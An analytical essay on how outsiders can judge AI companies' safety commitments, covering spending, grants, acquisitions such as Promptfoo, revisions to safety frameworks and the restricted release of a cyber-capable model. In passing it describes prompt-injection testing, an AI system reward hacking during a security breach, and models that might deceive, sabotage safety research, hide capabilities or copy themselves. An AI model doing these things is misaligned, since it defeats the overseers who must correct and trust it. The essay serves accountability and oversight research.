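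Anthropic's filing helps to show that the company can spare cash more easily than computing power. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A cash grant of $100 million would use less than a tenth of one per cent of what remains. But Anthropic told investors that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. A chip running safety experiments cannot also serve a customer or train the next model, so giving up chips is probably a better sign of commitment than giving up the same value in cash.

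Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A pledge of $8 billion for safety would sound large but would be only 1 per cent of that. He also thinks the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the prospectus. If he is right, Anthropic has reason to sound more cautious to the public than to investors, and outsiders should compare what it tells both groups.

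An outside reviewer's grade can reflect the quality of a company's safety research, which a budget cannot, but it does not show how much the company spent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a D+ for "existential safety", a category that includes safety research and support for outside researchers.

### Grants to outside researchers

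A grant is easier to verify than an internal budget because the recipient can confirm that the money arrived. In late 2023 OpenAI launched a $10 million programme for research on controlling superhuman AI. It offered laboratories and non-profits grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students fellowships of $150,000, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI launches $10M grants for superhuman AI safety and alignment research*.

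The $10 million grant programme is small compared with what OpenAI later agreed to spend on computing. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to the company that it had committed to buying $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. The programme comes to about $1 for every $55,000 in those two contracts.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because it signed the contracts about two years after it announced the grants and had become a much larger company by then. Comparing the grants with its 2023 research budget would be fairer. Even so, almost any large developer could afford $10 million, so the programme is very weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a serious cost for safety. The research may still be valuable, since $2 million can support a university team for years.

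Blockchain News described a $25 billion fund from OpenAI's nonprofit alongside computing plans that would cost around $1.4 trillion. The fund equals about 1.8% of that cost, but safety's share will be lower if the nonprofit also pays for other causes. Until the nonprofit publishes a breakdown, an outsider should not count the $25 billion as safety spending.

Although the OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, the people who control its money are also mostly the same people who oversee the company. Nine of its 11 directors sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026. Researchers who hope for a second grant may worry that the directors would refuse to fund work that embarrassed OpenAI, though the overlap does not show that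 they would. The Foundation could reduce that worry by letting outside scientists choose the recipients and guaranteeing in the grant contracts that researchers can publish whatever they find.

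## Judging acquisitions of safety and testing companies

A developer can also invest in safety by buying a company that specialises in it. The purchase is fairly good evidence that the buyer wants a skill it lacks, because good teams are expensive and take years to build, but it does not show that the skill will affect the buyer's own releases. A developer could buy an excellent testing company, assign its staff to a product for banks, and test its next model the same way it tested the last one.

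Six questions help an outsider judge an acquisition:

1. What did the buyer say the purchase was for?
2. Which product will the technology go into?
3. Will the buyer use it on its own frontier models, and can a bad result delay a release?
4. Do the skilled people stay, and do they keep doing the same work?
5. Can competitors and independent researchers still use the technology?
6. Did the company act as an independent check on the buyer, and does anyone else do so now?

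In judging the buyer's responsibility, what matters most is whether it uses the acquired company's tools and expertise on its own models. The loss of an independent check is easier to overlook, because an acquisition can make the buyer look more careful even though outsiders now know less about the buyer.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a 23-person company that makes software for testing AI applications. The software imitates an attacker by sending hostile messages to a chatbot or agent, recording which ones succeed and then refining them, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. It tests for weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of the model that reads it.

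OpenAI did not disclose the price of Promptfoo, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites a PitchBook valuation of $86 million after a funding round in July 2025. Promptfoo's core software was already free to use and modify, so OpenAI could have used it without buying the company. The purchase gave OpenAI the staff, the paid version for large companies and control over the project's future. This is decent evidence that OpenAI valued the staff's skill.

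The stated purpose was commercial. OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running "AI coworkers", which are agents that can work inside a company's systems. The announcement quoted OpenAI's technology chief for business applications and did not mention testing OpenAI's own models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) also described the deal as part of a push to help corporate customers reduce their risks.

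OpenAI had a similar motive for considering Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that OpenAI held early talks to buy the firm while trying to develop a substantial cybersecurity business. Making customers' software safer prevents real harm, but it also brings in enough revenue to cover its cost.

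There are hints that Promptfoo's work might also reach OpenAI's own models. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they would integrate their technology "within the model and infrastructure layers". By April, Promptfoo's project page listed both OpenAI and Anthropic as users. But a company could be listed because a single team tried the software, so the listing doesn't show that the results influenced a release.

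The Hugging Face break-in came four months after OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo. The break-in does not prove that the purchase failed, because Promptfoo's main business was testing customers' applications. For the same reason, the purchase is weak evidence of how OpenAI controls its most capable systems. OpenAI could make it stronger evidence by naming a frontier model that Promptfoo's staff tested before release and describing a problem they found and what OpenAI changed.

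### What has happened to the open-source project

Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would remain open source, continue to serve its existing customers and support models from many providers. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also promised to keep the current licence. Both promises about the code still held eight months later, on 9 November, when Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) found that the project still had its original MIT licence. Its latest release was two weeks old, and developers had changed the code that day.

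The MIT licence makes this promise stronger than most safety commitments. It lets anyone copy, change and sell the software, so OpenAI cannot take back versions already released. If OpenAI neglected the project, other developers could continue from the last open-source version. OpenAI could still reserve new features for paying customers. The free edition allows 10,000 probes, or test attacks, a month, and a cut to that limit would be an early sign that access was shrinking.

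OpenAI has since given itself a commercial reason to maintain Promptfoo. In June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its own product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November as the shutdown date for Evals. Customers who switched would be annoyed if Promptfoo were poorly maintained.

The code's public history includes the name or username behind each change, so an outsider can check whether the founders and early engineers are still contributing. Frequent updates alone do not show whether the original staff have stayed, because the project had more than 248 contributors at the time of the purchase.

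It is harder to check whether the software remains neutral. People use Promptfoo to compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and OpenAI now decides which tests its staff improve first. They might keep the tests for OpenAI's models more up to date simply because they know those models better. The Next Web noted that, according to Promptfoo's website, teams at Anthropic and Google used the tool. If those teams stopped using it, they might no longer trust OpenAI as its owner, or they might have found a better tool.

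### Measuring a loss of independence

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo probably did not remove an important check on OpenAI. Promptfoo mainly sold a tool that companies ran on their own applications, and Agent Security Index lists several alternatives, including Nvidia's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The loss would be more serious if a developer bought a company that regularly published unwelcome findings about the developer's models.

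Research on the drug industry suggests how to measure such a loss. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed thousands of drug projects to see whether development continued after another company bought them. Projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were less likely to continue than those that did not. The economists estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", made to end a project that might have competed with the buyer's own.

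OpenAI has clearly not shut down Promptfoo, but the same kind of comparison would work for published criticism. Suppose a testing company publishes ten critical findings a year about one developer and ten about its competitors. After that developer buys it, it publishes four about its new owner and nine about the competitors. Findings about competitors fell by one, so a general slowdown might explain one of the six missing findings about the owner. The other five are a rough estimate of what outsiders lost. Staff may still be finding those problems and reporting them privately, which could be good for safety, but outsiders would no longer know about them.

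A second comparison is with testing companies whose owners are not frontier developers. The security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and the software company Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. If testing companies with such owners kept criticising frontier models while those owned by developers stopped, developer ownership would be a likely cause. With so few companies, the result would be suggestive at best.

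### The talks with Goodfire

Goodfire works on interpretability, which means studying the inside of a model to find out why it behaves as it does. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information reported the talks in November in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Five billion dollars is about 58 times Promptfoo's last reported valuation. The talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership", and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

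Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another role (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). On 16 November, OpenAI named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

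A safety company's independence is useful to outsiders. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) opened with the Hugging Face break-in and called it an "unusually stark example" of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating. Goodfire had found a signal inside models that accompanies such cheating and built detectors for it. An OpenAI subsidiary might have needed permission to discuss the break-in so bluntly. That month Ai2, a non-profit developer of open models, also described how Goodfire had used Ai2's training data and tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

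Goodfire is not a neutral party, however. Anthropic is one of its investors, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

### Whether a purchase or a partnership is better evidence

The Goodfire partnership is better evidence of responsibility than the purchase of Promptfoo, mainly because OpenAI has said that Goodfire will work on OpenAI's training runs. Goodfire can also publish findings, work for other developers and end the partnership. A purchase would have taken away much of that freedom.

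Some invented figures show how much this might matter. Suppose that a developer has a 30% chance of being careful, and that 70% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones would buy a testing tool that they could sell to customers. Learning of such a purchase would raise the chance that the developer is careful to only 33%. Suppose instead that 50% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones would let an outside company study their training runs and publish what it found. Learning of that arrangement would raise the chance to 52%. If developers could block unwelcome findings, perhaps 40% of careless ones would agree to the arrangement, and the chance would rise to only 35%.

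The right to publish is therefore worth checking closely, and Apollo Research has clearer terms than Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The published description of Goodfire's role includes a promise of "learnings and findings" but no similar guarantee.

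None of the four has as much freedom as an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. For example, they said no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

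The best argument for a purchase is that Goodfire's researchers could probably see more as OpenAI employees, and might then prevent more harm. But outsiders could have less reason to believe that the purchase had improved safety. A purchase would also be harder to undo than the partnership, which OpenAI could let lapse.

OpenAI deserves only part of the credit for Goodfire's independence, since it had reportedly explored buying the company. Its interest in a deal worth more than $5 billion suggests that it badly wanted Goodfire's expertise, but it never had to spend the money. A careless developer would also have wanted Goodfire's help, just as it would have wanted the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the break-in.

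### Google, DeepMind and the ethics board

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to keep some control when they sold the company to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Press reports said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology, a condition few buyers of technology companies had accepted.

Google did not announce who sat on DeepMind's ethics board, what it could forbid or whether it had met. In January 2017 the Guardian was still asking what had happened to it. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that a confidential agreement gave the board control over any human-level AI DeepMind created. If so, the board had a great deal of power on paper, but outsiders could not read the agreement.

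Google's silence fits both a board that worked well in private and one that did nothing, so the promise of a board gave outsiders almost no information about how Google behaved after the purchase. It did give some information about DeepMind's founders, who used some of their bargaining power to ask for a safety condition when they could have asked for more money.

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had failed, after years of negotiation, to get Google to agree to a more independent legal structure for it. It also reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. These executives may be conscientious, but they also answer to the company whose projects they review.

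The founders also reportedly made it a condition that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. Outsiders could not read that promise either. But in 2018 Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and journalists noticed at once when it dropped the pledge in February 2025. Google could have made the ethics board similarly easy to follow by publishing its members' names, its powers and a yearly list of the projects it had reviewed, with any secret details removed.

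## Judging a published safety commitment and its revisions

Google's agreement with DeepMind about the ethics board was confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether Google kept it. A published safety framework is better evidence, because anyone can compare it with what the company does later. But the company can rewrite the framework, so outsiders need to judge both what the company promised and how easily it could get out of the promise.

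### Reading a framework as a promise

Most promises in a framework depend on what a model turns out to be able to do. Seven questions help show how much such a promise commits the company to. The table answers them for a clause about what Anthropic will do if it is ahead of its competitors, from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Question | Answer for this clause |
|---|---|
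| What is the trigger? | Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one |
| What must the company do? | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Who decides? | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy |
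| What is the deadline? | None |
| How would outsiders know? | Mainly from Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months with some passages removed |
| What are the exceptions? | The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| How can the company change the text? | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its members, and a new version can take effect on the day of publication |

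The required action is strict, since Anthropic might have to stop developing a model, but the trigger makes the promise much weaker. Anthropic would need clear evidence about work that its competitors keep secret, and it decides for itself whether the evidence is clear enough. It could therefore keep this promise for years without having to delay anything.

### Turning clauses into testable statements

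A good way to check a clause is to rewrite it as a statement that would be clearly true or false on a given date. The more details an outsider has to invent to do this, the less the company promised.

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required precautions. Under one fairly precise clause, a model would reach ASL-3 if, among other possible triggers, it succeeded on 50% of a listed set of tasks that tested whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. The clause can be restated as a testable statement: "Anthropic will not continue training a model that succeeds on half of these tasks until its ASL-3 security is in place." An outsider would need only the score and two dates to check it.

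Version 3.0 has a much vaguer clause about competitors' safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard works better than its own, and could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so. Almost any amount of work could count as keeping that promise. A testable version might say, "Within 60 days of learning about the safeguard, Anthropic will publish either a date for matching it or its reasons for not doing so." The 60-day deadline and the duty to publish are invented for this example.

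A company can still revise a precise commitment. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more tests but not automatically require stricter safeguards. It had concluded that models at that level did not need ASL-3 protection. Because the original clause was precise, outsiders could see exactly what Anthropic had given up.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

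Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind and that 11 others had followed by early 2026. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In a footnote, it rejected the idea that a catastrophic risk from its models would be acceptable because other companies' models posed one too.

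Anthropic later widened the exceptions. The first version allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it promised to press the US government for regulation if it did so. This exception was in a footnote, while the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was firmer than it was.

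Anthropic also made two changes shortly before ASL-3 first applied to one of its models. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before it activated ASL-3 protections, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

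Anthropic's reason for the May change was plausible. The company thought the main danger at this level came from many people getting past the safeguards on its public products, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Even so, Anthropic loosened the standard just as it had to meet it.

In October 2024, Anthropic also disclosed on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model (Anthropic, 2026). Few outsiders could have discovered this, so the admission is mildly encouraging. But the new version of the policy also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work. An outsider could fairly see evidence of both candour and leniency in the same document.

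### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It removed the pause commitment and stopped specifying safeguards for more than one level ahead. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It also introduces Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments".

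Some of the roadmap's goals are easier to check than the old promises. In February, for example, Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method for finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. The method had to perform at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October. It also preserves the goal's original wording, which makes it hard to soften a goal quietly after missing it. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and missing it would not have broken a promise.

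In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

1. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time they finished.
2. Governments had acted slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade them and other companies to require the same safeguards.
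3. Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

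Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more attention than publishing a worrying report. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They pointed out that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that if it believed only regulation could solve the problem, it should have pushed harder for regulation.

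Their final view was more favourable, because they preferred that Anthropic be honest about what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. This is a good defence of the revision but also a serious criticism of the original. If informed readers did not expect Anthropic to keep its pause commitment, people who trusted the company because of that commitment had trusted it too much.

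Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a separate pledge to pause that still applied after Anthropic rewrote its own policy.

### A threshold that moved as models approached it

Until February 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for AI that could do AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own.

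On 10 February Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed that threshold in version 3.0. It kept the higher one, which applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic did not abandon the work, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and the new Risk Reports cover similar material. Still, it removed a requirement that was about to become hard to avoid, and a careless company would also have wanted to do that.

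Anthropic then changed the definition of the remaining threshold twice, according to the change log in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April it specified that AI's capabilities had to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

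In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

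This announcement counts against the suspicion that Anthropic kept changing the definition to avoid ever crossing the threshold. Williams and Freund describe an argument for version 3.0, that a company has a reason not to admit crossing a threshold if the admission could force it to pause. The announcement gives that argument some support, because admitting the crossing had much milder consequences for Anthropic under the new policy.

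It is less clear what the admission obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. But Zinner notes that, a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have met the threshold as a company without having a model that triggers the review. It could settle the matter by commissioning a review anyway.

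### Clauses that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 also reversed how competitors affect Anthropic's commitments. Previously, Anthropic had to apply strict safeguards unless a competitor was moving ahead without them. Now it has to delay a model to reach the stricter standard only if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that its competitors meet a similar standard. The change matters most when evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually is among companies that keep their work secret. Anthropic used to have to apply the strict safeguards in that case, but now it may continue without a delay.

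The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version allows it to release a model with "High" capability if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Much of this was a change of labels, because the old ratings also took safeguards into account.

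The competitor clause in the 2025 version was a more important change. It allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The announcement requirement makes this clause easier to check than Anthropic's, since an outsider who found weaker safeguards and no announcement would know that OpenAI had broken its commitment.

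Google DeepMind made a looser change. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it planned to put a model on hold or take other precautions if the model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it might not adopt them unless others adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others, or promise to announce a decision to hold back. Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry a year later, so it was not the first to make its promises conditional in this way.

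Meta's dependence on competitors was less obvious because it was part of the condition for stopping development. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. It would not release a model that gave attackers significant help without enabling the whole attack. On a natural reading of "uniquely", a competitor could release an equally dangerous model, and Meta's model would no longer meet the condition for stopping. Meta would not have to announce an exception or change its policy.

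### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a precaution taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to have protection against misalignment in place before widely using a model with High cybersecurity capability inside the company. A misaligned model might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said this protection appeared to be missing and accused OpenAI of breaking both its own framework and a new California law.

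OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to an explanation in the model's safety report and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had not found that ability in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, although the tests measured it only indirectly.

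OpenAI's rule makes some sense. A model that can't stay on task for long has less opportunity to carry out a harmful plan, however good it is at hacking. But OpenAI published this interpretation of its framework together with the model that benefited from it. If it had amended the framework a month earlier, outsiders could have debated the rule before OpenAI relied on it.

The admission that the text was ambiguous also weakens OpenAI's defence, because it implies that a reasonable reader could have understood the framework as the Midas Project did. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A framework isn't a contract, but outsiders have good reason to treat it similarly, because a company that always gets the benefit of the doubt has an incentive to write vague promises.

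In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project describes the GPT-5.3-Codex case as part of a pattern and argues that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. But the group looks for violations, so it is less likely to notice a launch that a company quietly delayed to comply with its framework. The case is decent evidence that OpenAI interpreted one unclear rule in its own favour, but it cannot show how often the company does so.

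In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model had come close to "Critical", the top threshold for cybersecurity, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The timing was a reason for suspicion. But two weeks later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards, so the company evidently had not removed the threshold to avoid applying it.

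### Whether a company should be free to revise

A company that could never revise its framework would have to keep following rules it knew were wrong. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were mostly chatbots, and by 2026 they could write and run software and use computers by themselves. Some of Anthropic's guesses about which tests would matter were bound to be mistaken, and a company that keeps an outdated test may miss a danger that a better one would find.

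The argument that a promise does little good if only one company keeps it is more convincing for some dangers than for others. People who want help with a weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so one careful company may only send them elsewhere. But a company's own model might also escape or sabotage its successors, and holding that model back removes the risk of it doing so, whatever competitors do.

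Every developer also has a reason to believe that the world is safer if that developer stays ahead. OpenAI made a similar argument in December, warning that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to AI Today's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI proposed shared thresholds instead, but did not specify where the first one would be or how a company would pass it. The argument may be right, but a careless company could make it just as easily, so outsiders should not give a company much credit for making it.

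A promise is weak evidence of responsibility if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes burdensome. Revising the promise lets the company avoid most of the consequences of breaking it, because the company can describe the change as a lesson learned and truthfully say afterwards that it has followed its policy. Outsiders should therefore compare a company's conduct with both the version of the policy in force when it began training a model and the version in force at release.

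A company that drops a pause commitment may still pause. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may do so even when no rule requires it. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The delay is evidence about Anthropic's conduct, but the company chose when to pause and for how long, so nobody can rely on it to do the same next time.

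### Signs of a good-faith revision

Careful and careless companies both revise their frameworks, but a careful company has less reason to hide what it is doing. Five signs are worth looking for:

1. Notice. The company publishes the new text well before it takes effect, and keeps the old rules for any model already in training.
2. Reasons. It explains each weaker promise separately and gives evidence that others can examine.
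3. A change log. It keeps every old version online, with a marked-up copy showing what it added and deleted.
4. Outside review. Someone who does not depend on the company for money comments publicly before the board approves the change.
5. Replacement. It gives up an old safeguard only in exchange for one that would be comparably hard to evade.

Anthropic explains the reasons for its revisions well, and its change log is unusually detailed. But as of May 2026, its policy page linked to marked-up copies of several small revisions and not of the largest, version 3.0. Its summaries can also understate changes. It described the April changes as "mostly clarificatory", though it acknowledged that the new definition of the AI research threshold made some substantive changes. Outsiders should read the marked-up text where there is one.

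Anthropic does less well on notice, since a new version of its policy can take effect the day it is published, and the policy doesn't require an outside review of changes to the text. But Anthropic has strengthened some checks. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers. In July, Anthropic weakened another check. It now has to share completely unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

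A notice period would be the most useful addition for any of these companies. If a company had to wait six months before a weaker rule took effect, it could still correct mistakes, but it could not easily rewrite the rule to release a model it had already finished. The company could exempt changes that strengthen a safeguard, and changes made in an emergency if an outside reviewer agreed that the emergency was real.

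## Checking what companies do when safety is costly

A company can rewrite its framework, so its decisions when safety requires a sacrifice are better evidence of responsibility than its promises. Careful and careless companies are easiest to tell apart when the safe choice would mean losing a large contract, missing a launch date or giving up a lead over competitors.

To judge a company's safety decision, an outsider needs to know what the company expected to give up, whether the decision also served its interests, and whether a careless company would have done the same. A profitable decision can be sincere, but if profit alone could explain it, outsiders learn little about what the company would do if safety lost it money.

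### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

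Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales before releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The donations were purely a cost, but the credits also worked as free samples, because partners who wanted to continue afterwards would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

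Sam Altman called Anthropic's warning about Mythos "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing it to building a bomb and then selling chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but others had similar suspicions. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the warning and that two months later the model was no longer considered too dangerous to release.

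Outside evidence suggests that the danger was real, which weakens the marketing explanation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported a "step up over previous frontier models". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released to the public without causing a catastrophe.

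A careless company might also have restricted the model. Anthropic has told investors that demand for its computing power exceeds supply, and a company short of chips loses less by limiting an expensive model to a few large customers. A careless company would also have feared lawsuits if criminals used its product to attack a hospital. But a company that cared only about sales would probably have released the model sooner with weaker safeguards. The restriction is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will delay a valuable product for a couple of months. It shows more than Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back Claude, because this time competitors were already selling strong models.

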